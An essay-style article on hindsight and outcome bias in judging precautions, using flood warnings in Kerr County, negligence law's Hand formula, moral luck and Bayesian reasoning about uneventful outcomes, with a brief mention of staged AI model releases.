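# Hindsight bias in judging whether early precautions were justified

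## Judging a precaution after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to overestimate how probable or foreseeable that outcome was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers that featured it. It matters for precautions because an official spends money, or stops people from doing something they want to do, to prevent a harm that may never come. The public tends to judge that decision months or years later, when everyone knows whether the harm came. People have argued about whether precautions were justified in the cases of flood defences, computer repairs before the year 2000, the ozone layer, pandemics and, since 2019, AI companies' decisions to hold back their models.

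Suppose a river town's council pays $60,000 in autumn for a flood watch. All winter a crew reads the gauges, keeps the culverts clear of branches and stands ready to wake people on the riverside streets at night. By spring no street has flooded. At the next council meeting a resident asks whether the money was wasted, and the council has no flood to cite in reply.

### Four outcomes and their usual verdicts

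The council either pays for the watch or does not, and the town either suffers flood damage or does not. People tend to judge each of the four combinations differently.

| | Harm came | No harm came |
|---|---|---|
| **The town acted** | Credit for foresight, or complaints of "too little" if losses were heavy | "Overreaction", "waste", "crying wolf" |
| **The town did not act** | Blame and demands for an inquiry | Silence: nobody reviews the decision |

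For a decade, officials in Kerr County, Texas, discussed a flood warning system for the Guadalupe River that would have cost about $1 million, or 1.5% of the county's annual budget. Some residents objected to the price and to the noise of repeated alarms. In 2017 the council of Kerrville, the county's largest city, voted 4–0 against joining a grant application that would have required the city to contribute $50,000, according to WABE's *A decade of missed opportunities*. The river flooded on the night of 4 July 2025. The floods that summer killed 136 people, 28 of them at a girls' camp, according to KTBB's *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*. The county judge explained the lack of sirens by telling reporters from The Texas Tribune (2025) and elsewhere that "the public reeled at the cost". A council member in a neighbouring town called the failure to act "unfathomable". In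 nearby Comfort, a three-minute siren blast had helped to evacuate the town of 2,000.

The 2017 vote may well have been a mistake given what the council knew about the river at the time. A flood had killed eight people from a church camp in the county in 1987, and there had been another deadly flood in 2015. The deaths in 2025 don't strengthen the case against the vote, because they happened after it.

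CBS News' *Did the newly installed flood sirens in the Texas Hill Country work?* reports that the county had sirens when the river flooded again in July 2026, and that officials credited them with getting people out. A Kerrville resident whose phone had gone off about every two hours one night told reporters, in a story KTBB carried, that everyone would now rather "err on the side of too much".

Like the imaginary town, the farmers of southern Africa in 1998 belong in the top right-hand cell. Forecasters had warned that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made drought more likely there. Farmers planted less, the drought did not come, and there was a public backlash. Many people had mistaken a higher chance of poor rain for a definite prediction. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, use this case to explain why relief agencies so rarely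 act on forecasts. When the hazard fails to arrive, others blame the person who acted, so staff wait for certainty, which forecasts cannot provide.

A town that skips the watch and does not flood faces no such pressure. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that societies do not usually set up inquiries into policy decisions that turn out well. A council can therefore take this risk for years without anyone noticing.

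### What "overreaction" can mean

When the town took precautions and no harm followed, two different histories can look the same to the council by spring. The river may never have risen far enough to flood the streets, so they would have stayed dry without any precautions. Or the river may have risen in January, and the water drained through culverts that the crew had cleared the week before.

People can sometimes easily tell a successful precaution from a false alarm, which is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. In 1995 about 200,000 people in the Netherlands left their homes because the dykes might fail, and the dykes held. An evacuation does not strengthen a dyke, so these would have held anyway. Forecasters can likewise count false alarms directly from their records, because a storm warning does not affect the storm. This method fails when a precaution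 acts on the danger itself, as clearing a culvert does, or as repairing software before the year 2000 did. Successes and false alarms then look the same in the records, because no harm follows in either case. Telling them apart requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the precaution.

The resident who says "overreaction" may be making any of three complaints. The mildest is that the outcome was uneventful, meaning that the feared harm did not occur, for whatever reason. Anyone can check that by walking through the streets. The second is that the watch was unneeded, because the harm would not have occurred without it either. The winter's gauge readings are evidence for or against that claim. The third is that the watch was unjustified, because it was not worth $60,000 on the evidence the council had in the autumn. Only the third complaint criticises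 the council's judgement and deserves the word "overreaction".

People conclude from an uneventful winter that the watch was unneeded, and from there that it was unjustified, without noticing that these are separate claims. Neither conclusion follows. The watch may have been needed even though the winter was uneventful, and it may have been justified even if it was unneeded. Most fire insurance turns out to be unneeded, yet few householders regret buying it. A precaution can also be needed but unjustified. For example, a council might hire the crew as a personal favour, with no forecast to support the decision, and the crew might happen to save the town.

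### Two biases and a paradox

Suppose forecasters told the council in autumn that a damaging flood had a one-in-ten chance of happening, and the winter was then dry. By spring, a resident who heard that figure may remember it as one in fifty, or insist that anyone could have seen a dry winter coming. Roese and Vohs divide this hindsight bias into three levels: misremembering one's own earlier estimate, believing that the outcome had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Researchers measure it either by asking the same people for a probability before and after the event, or by comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not. The studies of legal judgement that Roese and Vohs cite include a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city, a drawbridge and a flood.

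Hindsight bias is easy to mistake for ordinary learning, and experienced decision makers often confuse the two. Roese and Vohs distinguish them by whether people apply the new knowledge to the future or to the past. The council may properly use the dry winter to plan for next winter, but it is an error to use it to judge what the council should have known last autumn.

Outcome bias, which is separate from hindsight bias, is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the information available to the decider is held fixed. Baron and Hershey described to 20 students a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician decided to operate. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their ratings averaged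 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. A preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), repeated the experiment with 692 online participants.

A resident with hindsight bias gets the odds wrong, while one with outcome bias can remember the one-in-ten forecast correctly and still rate the council lower because nothing happened. Baron and Hershey distinguish these as two ways an outcome can affect a verdict, one by changing the judged probability and the other directly, and they note that the two can work together. A dated record of the forecast guards against misremembered odds, but it may do little about outcome bias, since the students in the heart-surgery experiment had the odds in front of them.

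Outcomes still have some value as evidence despite both biases. Baron and Hershey accept that they can be informative when the judge does not know what the decider knew, and across a run of similar decisions, where results gradually reveal the true odds. Ten dry winters after ten forecasts of an even chance of flooding would be good grounds for distrusting the forecaster, while one dry winter after a forecast of a one-in-ten chance would be almost none.

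The preparedness paradox makes all of this worse, because a successful precaution removes the visible evidence that it was needed. Even a perfectly fair-minded judge who looked at the dry streets in spring would lack that evidence, so the paradox, unlike the two biases, is not a mistake in reasoning. Hindsight bias then makes it easy to assume that a quiet winter was always going to be quiet. This was less of a problem for Kerr County's sirens in 2026, since everybody could see the flood they had warned of. Even there, the counterfactual is open to dispute. In CBS News' *A year after catastrophic floods, Texas expands warning sirens*, one riverside landowner said that sirens would have made no difference in 2025, because nobody could have heard them over the storm.

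### The action threshold

To call a precaution unjustified, one needs a standard for when it would have been justified. Forecasters have a simple one. Let C be the cost of the precaution, p the probability of harm without it, and L the avoidable loss, which is the part of the damage that a fully effective precaution would prevent. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is the cheaper course when C is less than pL, which is to say when

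p > C / L.

The ratio on the right is the action threshold. Damage that no precaution could prevent cancels out because the town suffers it whether or not it acts. *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) shows this in its derivation.

Few precautions are fully effective. A flood warning may come too late, or residents may be away, or ignore it, or carry the wrong things upstairs. Verkade and Werner multiply the probabilities of getting past each of these obstacles. With the values that the British government had set as targets for its flood agency, a warning saves half of what a perfect one would. If e stands for this effectiveness, the precaution saves eL instead of L, and the rule becomes

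p > C / (eL).

The watch costs $60,000, and a fully effective response to a flood would save the town $2 million. If the watch were fully effective, the threshold would be a flood probability of 60,000 / 2,000,000, or 3%. At an effectiveness of one half, it is 6%. The forecasters put the chance of a flood at 10%, so the expected saving was 0.10 × 0.5 × $2 million = $100,000, against a cost of $60,000. The watch was therefore justified, even though no flood would follow it in nine winters out of ten. Had the forecast been 4%, the expected saving would have been $40,000, and the council should not have paid for the watch, even if a flood had come that winter.

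A justified policy can thus produce many apparent failures. In one British trial, only 9 of 36 flood advisories preceded an actual flood, so anyone who acted on all of them would have acted in vain three times out of four. Advisories of that quality would still be well worth acting on for the imaginary town, with its threshold of 6%. Yet Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that British emergency responders said they could do little beyond raising awareness unless at least 70% of alarms proved correct. That threshold makes sense for an action that costs 70% of the loss it would prevent, but it is far too high for cheap actions.

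Part of the explanation may be that acting in vain has its own costs. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add a term, D, for costs such as dismantling the preparations and damage to the agency's reputation. D applies only when no harm comes, and it changes the threshold to (C + D) / (eL + D). If acting before a dry winter costs the town a further $40,000, say because residents take the next warning less seriously, the threshold rises from 6% to about 9.6%, and a forecast of 10% only just exceeds it.

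The rule also minimises average losses over many decisions, but a town might care about more than the average. Stephenson (2025) derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value for the same model. A town that one bad flood would bankrupt could reasonably pay for protection somewhat below the threshold.

The larger difficulty is finding the numbers. Even for floods, one of the most familiar hazards, *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* reports that empirical studies of how much money warnings save are rare. It cites an analysis of Europe's flood awareness system in which the estimated return on each euro invested ranged from 4 to 409 euros, mostly because the avoided losses were uncertain. In Kerr County, the cost is known to within a few thousand dollars (CBS News reported $716,000 for eight sirens), but people who live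 on the river disagree about the sirens' effectiveness.

When a danger has never occurred, there are no past frequencies from which to estimate p. L comes from a scenario, and e is a guess about a measure that nobody has tried in earnest. Usually only C is on record, and the recorded figure leaves out whatever the precaution stopped people from doing. A very large L also makes the verdict depend on a probability too small to check. If the avoidable loss were $2 trillion, the same half-effective $60,000 watch would be worth buying at a probability of 6 in 100 million, which nobody can distinguish from zero by observation.

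People disagree about how to judge a precaution after the event. Decision analysts commonly hold that it should be judged by what was known when it was taken, whatever happened next. Critics of repeated alarms answer that uneventful outcomes are also evidence and should count against those who raised the alarm. Others find from the history of disasters that ignoring a credible warning has been the more common error, so they would give the benefit of the doubt to those who act early.

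## The view that a precaution should be judged by what was known at the time

Judging a precaution ex ante means using only the information available before the outcome, while judging it ex post means taking the outcome into account. People who favour ex ante judgement think the resident of the river town should ask whether the flood watch was worth $60,000 given a one-in-ten forecast, regardless of the dry winter that followed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has used this reasoning to defend the company's 2019 decision to publish its language model GPT-2 in stages.

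The main argument for the view is that people control their choices but not their luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines the Control Principle as the idea that people deserve moral praise or blame only for what depends on factors under their control. If two drivers obey every rule of the road and one of them kills a dog that runs in front of the car, hardly anyone would blame that driver more than the other. On this view, the council should be judged on its decision to pay for the watch, not on the weather, which it could not control.

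A further practical argument is that a standard that depends on the outcome cannot help the council decide. The council has to decide in autumn, so it can follow the instruction "pay for a watch when the forecast is above 6%" but not "pay for a watch only before winters in which the river will flood".

### A thousand warnings

A hypothetical official receives 1,000 independent warnings over a career, each with a 2% chance of harm. Each precaution costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 100, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1%, and the official should act every time. Acting on all 1,000 warnings costs 1,000. Without the precautions, about 20 of the harms would have occurred, so the official avoids losses of about 2,000 and comes out about 1,000 ahead.

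Yet about 980 of those precautions were unneeded. The other 20 worked, so a critic who went through the files one by one would find that all 1,000 precautions were paid for and that no disaster followed any of them.

Luck matters little over the whole career. The number of harms averted would usually fall between 11 and 29, with less than a 1% chance of falling below the 10 needed to cover the cost. Luck matters a great deal over a shorter stretch, since even after 34 warnings there is an even chance that every precaution so far was unneeded.

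If each warning instead carried only a 0.5% chance of harm, acting on all of them would still cost 1,000 but would avoid losses of only about 500, so the official should have ignored them. The files would still show 1,000 payments and no disaster, so only the evidence behind the warnings would show whether acting on them was sound.

In *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking*, Schwarcz (2024) applies similar reasoning to companies. A manufacturer of diesel engines might expand based on a sound forecast and then fail because the government unexpectedly bans vehicles that run on fossil fuels. Schwarcz argues against presuming that the managers were at fault. He quotes the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi, who wrote in 1990 that a risk policy should be judged by its effect on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

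### Negligence and the Hand formula

Courts have long had to judge precautions after harm has occurred. In a negligence case, the injured person claims that the defendant should have prevented the harm, but an American court must assess the defendant's care by what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury (Kamin and Rachlinski, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995).

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which sank in New York in January 1944. Its attendant had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon. In his absence, two men working with a tug adjusted the mooring lines, which then gave way, and six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether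 the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

B < P × L.

Dividing both sides by L gives P > B / L, which is the action threshold for a fully effective precaution in different notation.

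Hand put no numbers into his formula. He judged the risk from conditions that anyone could have seen before the accident: the days were short, wartime traffic filled the harbour, and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. He did not argue that the risk must have been high because the barge sank. He weighed the risk against the burden on the attendant, accepting that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

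To apply the formula correctly, jurors have to ignore the fact that the accident happened. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, reports that psychologists have found no technique that reliably makes this possible, so courts work around the difficulty. They often exclude evidence of safety improvements the defendant made after the accident, since jurors might take these as a sign that the danger had been obvious. Courts also compare the defendant's conduct with a norm that existed before the accident, such as a safety regulation or the custom among doctors.

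Negligence cases usually concern a precaution that somebody failed to take, while the resident of the river town is complaining about one that the council took, but the same comparison of cost and risk applies to both.

On this view, later knowledge should not excuse a careless decision. *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* (2014) argues that a doctor should be liable for harming a patient with a treatment that was negligent when she gave it, even if doctors have come to regard it as reasonable by the time of the trial. The article reports that nobody appears to have brought such a case, and suggests that patients and their lawyers wrongly assume that conduct which looks reasonable at trial must be legally reasonable.

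### The business judgment rule

American company directors have stronger protection. Under the business judgment rule, as Schwarcz describes it, a court upholds a director's decision if the director made it in good faith, with the care of a reasonably prudent person, and in the reasonable belief that it served the company. The rule is meant partly to encourage able people to serve as directors, and partly to stop judges, who generally lack business experience, from second-guessing reasonable decisions. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they benefit when directors take good risks. But a director whose company fails may lose both job and reputation, and is likely to be too cautious already.

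A judge who uses Hand's formula repeats the comparison of costs and risks with the information the defendant had. Under the business judgment rule, the judge looks mainly at how the directors reached their decision and leaves the comparison to them. Rachlinski states that officers and directors are not liable for negligent business decisions. The rule therefore protects some decisions that were poor even on the evidence available at the time.

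Engert and Goldluecke offer an economic justification for courts' leniency toward managers. In their model, a court sees only an imperfect signal of whether a manager took care. If the signal is very noisy, even careful managers face too great a risk of liability, and the court does better to ignore the signal. That fits a rule of holding managers liable only in egregious cases, where the signal is clear.

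Schwarcz notes that the rule's protection applies mainly to lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf under state law. A federal court in California also read the rule as covering only directors, so it allowed a government agency to sue a failed bank's officers over risky construction loans.

Trustees, who invest money for other people, long had a much harsher rule. In the eighteenth century, English courts drew up a short list of approved investments, at first only government bonds. A trustee who bought anything else and lost money had to cover the loss, however sensible the purchase had seemed. Rachlinski says that trustees therefore tended to choose safe investments with low returns. He regards trustee law as a case in which hindsight bias misled the courts.

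### Moral luck

If people should be blamed only for what they control, the outcome should make no difference to blame, but to most people it plainly does. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s as "moral luck". In Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. He has only a minor lapse to regret if nothing happens, but he will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

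Nagel extends the point to political decisions made under uncertainty. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Nagel writes, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be the moral disaster for which people remember him. Nagel argues that what is known at the time cannot make such a decision immune to later reproach, because the outcome determines what the person has done.

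Hindsight bias does not explain these reactions. Nagel describes someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running and who knows, while running upstairs, that the verdict will be "careless" if the baby is safe and "something awful" if the baby has drowned. The person can predict both verdicts before learning the outcome, without misjudging any probability.

One answer from defenders of the Control Principle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people use outcomes as evidence about things they can't observe directly. Someone who succeeds at murder was probably more committed to the plan than someone who tried and failed, and if people knew that the two had been equally committed, they would judge them alike. Kneer and Machery's psychological studies give this some support. Participants who saw two scenarios side by side that differed only in outcome tended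 to find both people equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they inferred that the person had been more negligent.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates how much a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. He argues that a driver who kills a child is responsible for more than an equally careless driver who met nobody, but is no more blameworthy. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels "agent-regret", which is stronger than a bystander's sorrow and may make him want to compensate the family. Some philosophers hold that such feelings are appropriate and that people mistake them for judgements of guilt. Critics reply that if greater harm makes greater self-blame appropriate, there is no good reason to deny moral luck.

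A deeper difficulty is that luck affects what happens before a decision as well as after it. The council did not choose the river, and the quality of its forecast may have depended on which forecasters it happened to have. Nagel argues that if people consistently discounted everything outside a person's control, almost nothing would remain to judge. Defenders of ex ante judgement discount only the luck that follows a decision, and the Control Principle alone does not justify that limit.

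People who hold this view can reply that they are judging a decision, not a person's moral worth. Whether a one-in-ten forecast justified spending $60,000 on the watch doesn't depend on what one thinks about blame. Even Nagel says it "seems rational" to concentrate on the decision in light of the probabilities, although he doesn't think this settles the matter. The reply explains how to judge whether a precaution was "unjustified", but not what the decision-maker owes other people afterwards. If a town orders an evacuation on good evidence and no flood comes, the order may have been right, but the town may still owe something to a shopkeeper who went bankrupt as a result.

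### Excuses after the event

A more practical worry is that judging officials by what was known at the time makes bad decisions easy to excuse. An official who panicked or ignored a warning can say that the evidence looked very different then, and few people will be able to contradict them by the time the decision is judged.

The obvious remedy for hindsight bias is to require evidence from before the outcome, such as dated forecasts, minutes and cost estimates. Schwarcz wants the law to protect managers whose statistical analysis reasonably justified their decision, partly because this standard would be more objective than the business judgment rule. Courts can also penalise a false account. The attendant of the barge *Anna C* made up a story about his absence, and Judge Hand treated the lie as evidence that the attendant had no real excuse.

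Records are less useful when the decision-maker wrote them with a future inquiry in mind, or chose numbers to get the answer they wanted. Even an honest calculation may leave out the people who bear the risk. Schwarcz argues that managers whose decisions could seriously harm the public should try to count the public's losses as well as those of the firm and its investors.

Facts learned later are sometimes the best way to test an excuse. In one American case, a police officer shot a driver who turned out to be unarmed. The majority of a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether the officer was telling the truth. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, most courts have since sided with the majority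 in cases where an officer says the person appeared to be reaching for a weapon but nobody found one.

The dissenters had a point that also applies to precautions. If a council claims that the river was about to overflow in January, later gauge readings are relevant to whether anyone could have believed it. A strict ban on later evidence protects honest decision-makers from hindsight, but it also protects dishonest ones. Rachlinski adds that judges may cite hindsight bias as a convenient reason to dismiss claims from plaintiffs they disfavour, such as investors suing under federal securities law.

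### Ignorance that the decider could have avoided

"We acted on what we knew" is a poor defence for someone who avoided finding out more. The owner of the *Anna C* could truthfully say that no one on board had noticed the leak, but only because the barge was unattended. Courts therefore ask what a defendant should have known as well as what the defendant did know.

Ex ante judgement can handle this by treating the search for information as a decision with its own costs and benefits. In the example of the 1,000 warnings, suppose the official could have bought a test, for 0.1 per warning, that showed which warnings were real. Testing every warning would have cost 100 and acting on the 20 real ones another 20, for a total of 120 instead of 1,000. An official who knew about the test but acted on every warning without using it wasted 880, even though acting on them all was better than ignoring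 them all. This criticism doesn't depend on knowing how any particular warning turned out.

The accuracy of real tests is uncertain, and a decision-maker has to guess how much a further study would reveal before paying for it. Rachlinski warns that hindsight bias can enter whenever a court asks what someone should have known. After a disaster, everyone knows which gauge mattered, so the council's failure to read it looks inexcusable, even though the gauge was one of many things the council might have checked beforehand.

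Custom offers a partial solution, since a court can ask whether the decider made the checks that others in the same position normally made. But everyone in a trade may be careless in the same way. Hand reviewed an 1843 case in which a judge held a schooner's owners liable for leaving her unattended in a gale in Provincetown Harbor, although leaving ships unattended was the custom there. There may also be no custom for dealing with a new danger.

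Past outcomes are also part of what a decider should know, and a council that never checked its forecaster's record would be negligent too.

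## The view that uneventful outcomes count against those who raised the alarm

Critics of repeated alarms hold that when a feared harm fails to arrive, the danger was probably smaller than people claimed, and whoever raised the alarm should lose some credibility. They reason from cases like that of a river town's forecaster who has called for a flood watch every autumn for twenty years, though the river has stayed low every winter. A resident who now trusts the forecaster less is being reasonable. If uneventful outcomes never counted, nobody could check a warning. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this kind of suspicion to several decades of American health and environmental scares in *But is it true?* (1995).

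If a flood would raise a resident's confidence in the forecaster, a dry winter must lower it. This is because his present confidence should equal the average of the confidence he would have after each outcome, weighted by how likely he thinks that outcome is. But a rare flood might raise his confidence a lot, while each dry winter lowers it only slightly.

### Rational hindsight

Psychologists usually call it an error to let a dry winter affect what people think the council ought to have known. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that doing so is often reasonable.

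One of his reasons is that people judging a decision rarely have all the evidence the decision-maker had. A juror in a derailment case reads a summary, which can't convey everything a long-serving railroad employee has seen. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so learning that a train derailed gives the juror some reason to think the employee had seen signs of danger. Likewise, a dry winter gives residents some reason to think the forecaster's full data were less alarming than the public warning.

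Hedden also argues that a judge who has all the evidence may still be unsure what it shows. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer and the other gives 0.001, so she is about half confident that the person will fall ill. If the person does, she should become more confident in the version that gave 0.999. Baron and Hershey, by contrast, treat using an outcome as a bias when the judge already has all the decider's information. Hedden's argument does little to excuse the students in Baron and Hershey's heart-surgery experiment, though, because they already knew the odds and could learn almost nothing more from one death.

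Hedden accepts that people may revise too much, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But he warns that hiding outcomes from jurors, which some legal scholars have proposed to prevent hindsight bias, could make their verdicts less accurate.

Legal scholars have debated the same question. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (2023) gives the example that a road accident may suggest how fast a driver was going. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, uses the term "rational hindsight" for a court's correct revision of its beliefs after an accident. He compares two cars, both measured at 66 miles per hour where the limit was 65. A speed camera recorded one, and an expert estimated the speed of the other from brake marks and broken glass after a crash. Both methods can be wrong, and they are equally accurate. Because speed makes a crash harder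 to avoid, the court has more reason to believe that the crashed car was speeding than that the other car was.

Pelled's other example is an oil refinery that has exploded. Evidence apart from the explosion suggests a 90% chance that the company took proper care. The probability of an explosion was 0.1% with proper care and 20% without it. The odds that the company was negligent are therefore 0.1 × 0.2 to 0.9 × 0.001, or about 22 to 1, so the explosion raises the probability of negligence from 10% to 96%.

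If the refinery had not exploded, the same calculation would have lowered the probability of negligence only from 10% to about 8%, because even a careless refinery usually operates safely for the period. An uneventful period is therefore weak evidence about whether someone was careless, although a disaster can be nearly conclusive. The same is true of a warning that gives a small chance of harm, since most people expect nothing to happen whether or not the warning is sound.

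A court can also create bad incentives even when it reasons correctly. Drivers who know that a court will think worse of them after a crash may slow down more than is worthwhile. Pelled finds that rational hindsight worsens this excessive caution when precautions are not very effective, but can correct carelessness when they are very effective.

Sanchirico (2003) accepts in *Finding Error* that hindsight bias affects the people who decide facts in court, but says commentators have failed to separate it from a reasonable use of outcomes in judging what others believed. In the reasonable use, a person first revises their own estimate of how likely the event was in light of the outcome, then treats that estimate as some guide to what other people would have estimated.

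Even Baron and Hershey argued in 1992 that researchers had not shown judgement by outcomes to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet. Just as a wet street is weaker evidence of rain when streets often get wet for other reasons, a dry winter is weaker evidence against a forecaster who warned of floods when good forecasters often warn of floods that don't come.

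### What a run of non-events proves

Suppose the town does not know which of two kinds of forecaster it has. A good one's warnings come true 10% of the time and a poor one's come true 1% of the time. After one uneventful winter, the odds that the town has the good forecaster are multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of a non-event:

0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91.

Someone who began 50% confident would be about 48% confident after one uneventful winter. Twenty such winters multiply the odds by 0.91 twenty times, or by about 0.15 in total, which lowers confidence to 13%. The resident from the beginning of this section is right to have changed his mind, though each winter on its own gave him little reason to.

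When harms are rarer, it takes much longer to tell a good forecaster from a poor one. If the good forecaster's warnings come true 2% of the time and the poor one's 0.2%, the good forecaster is still ten times as reliable, but twenty non-events multiply the odds that a forecaster is the good one by only about 0.7. A correct warning multiplies those odds by 10 in both cases, so one success can outweigh a long run of apparent failures.

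| How often warnings come true (good against poor forecaster) | Odds multiplied by, after 1 non-event | After 20 non-events | Non-events needed to cancel one correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 1% | 0.91 | 0.15 | about 24 |
| 2% against 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.70 | about 127 |

The council, whose action threshold is 6%, can use these numbers to decide when to stop acting on warnings. Suppose it starts out 75% confident that its forecaster is the 10% kind rather than the 1% kind. A warning then implies a flood risk of 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 1%, or 7.75%, so the council should pay. After ten winters in which the river stays low, its confidence has dropped to 54% and a warning implies a risk of about 5.8%. The council should ignore this forecaster from then on, although it was right to pay in each of the ten years.

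A town facing a much larger loss would reach a different answer from the same record. If its action threshold were 0.5%, even the poor forecaster's warnings would be worth acting on, so learning whether its forecaster was good or poor would not change what it should do.

Forecasters who give a disaster a higher probability should lose credibility faster when it doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster says every autumn that there is a 50% chance of a flood that winter, and another says 2%. The chance of five winters in a row without a flood is about 3% if the first is right and 90% if the second is right. Residents who remember both as having "predicted a flood" will judge the second too harshly or the first too leniently.

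A related calculation shows how large a risk could remain after a run of uneventful cases. If each of n independent cases has probability p of harm, the probability of no harm in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which such a run would still happen at least one time in twenty. For small p, this value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper bound on the risk the rule of three.

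Twenty uneventful cases therefore put the upper bound at roughly 15% (13.9% by the exact formula). Excluding a risk of 1% takes about 300 such cases, and excluding a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000. By this standard, a town that gets one flood warning a year would need about 300 years without a flood to rule out a 1% risk. Someone with strong reasons to expect floods, such as old high-water marks on the church wall, could still reasonably believe the risk is above the bound, because the bound doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true risk lies below it.

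### Wildavsky's scares

The critics' case is stronger when they can list many alarms. Wildavsky's list begins with a 1959 scare about cranberries and goes on to the sweetener saccharin, the insecticide DDT, the chemical dump at Love Canal, asbestos, acid rain and global warming. He titled the chapter on asbestos and Alar, a chemical used on apples, "No runs, no hits, all errors". According to a New York Times reviewer, Wildavsky found claims of imminent catastrophe, aside from ozone depletion, to be "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". In his conclusion, he rejects the precautionary principle, which in its usual form holds that regulators should act against a possible harm before science has established it.

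Wildavsky counted the disasters that failed to happen, but he also applied the ex ante test, asking whether the evidence available at the time had justified the early scares. The critics add that a record of overstated evidence should make people more sceptical of the next alarm.

It is less clear which later alarms an uneventful outcome should count against. The cranberry scare concerned a herbicide alleged to cause cancer, and has no obvious bearing on whether refrigerants damage the ozone layer. Alarms do bear on each other when they rest on the same method. Wildavsky gave a chapter to whether experiments on rodents predict cancer in humans. If these experiments greatly exaggerate the danger, one discredited scare based on them is a good reason to doubt another, even if the chemicals have nothing in common.

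An author who writes about scares will also tend to pick alarms already regarded as scares, which makes alarms in general look less reliable than they are. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about fluoridated water, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he looked for features visible from the start that separated true warnings from false alarms. He considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it. His method uses past outcomes to decide which new alarms deserve doubt, which is more useful than doubting them all equally.

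Even so, the source of an alarm is an imperfect guide to whether it is justified. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, notes that Rachel Carson, who warned the public about DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, outside any research institution. The review adds that her audience remembered the false alarm over cranberries but still took up her warning.

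### When an uneventful outcome is weak evidence

A non-event counts against a warning only if it would have been less likely had the warning been sound. This is often untrue when people act on the warning. If the town responds to every forecast and its precautions prevent half the damage, damage follows 5% of the good forecaster's warnings and 0.5% of the poor one's. Twenty undamaged winters then multiply the odds that the forecaster is good by 0.40 instead of 0.15. If the precautions prevented all damage, the multiplier would be 1, and the town could learn nothing about its forecaster from any number of undamaged winters. This is why people still disagree about the computer repairs made before the year 2000. In *The misallocation of scepticism*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2006), considered them far too expensive.

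The calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty warnings issued during one long drought are closer to one test than to twenty, because the drought that kept the river low in the first month probably kept it low in the others. The risk may also change over time. A new housing estate upstream can send more water into the river, so forty dry winters before it was built are weak evidence about the first winter afterward.

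Some warnings are about harm that would only appear years later. Cancers can take decades to develop, so a few healthy years after people are exposed to a chemical prove very little, and Mazur had good reason to look back over 30 years or more. Wildavsky's book contained a scorecard on global warming, but most of the harm that climate scientists were warning about in 1995 lay well in the future. He could not yet count the absence of that harm against them, although he could fairly criticise their evidence and models.

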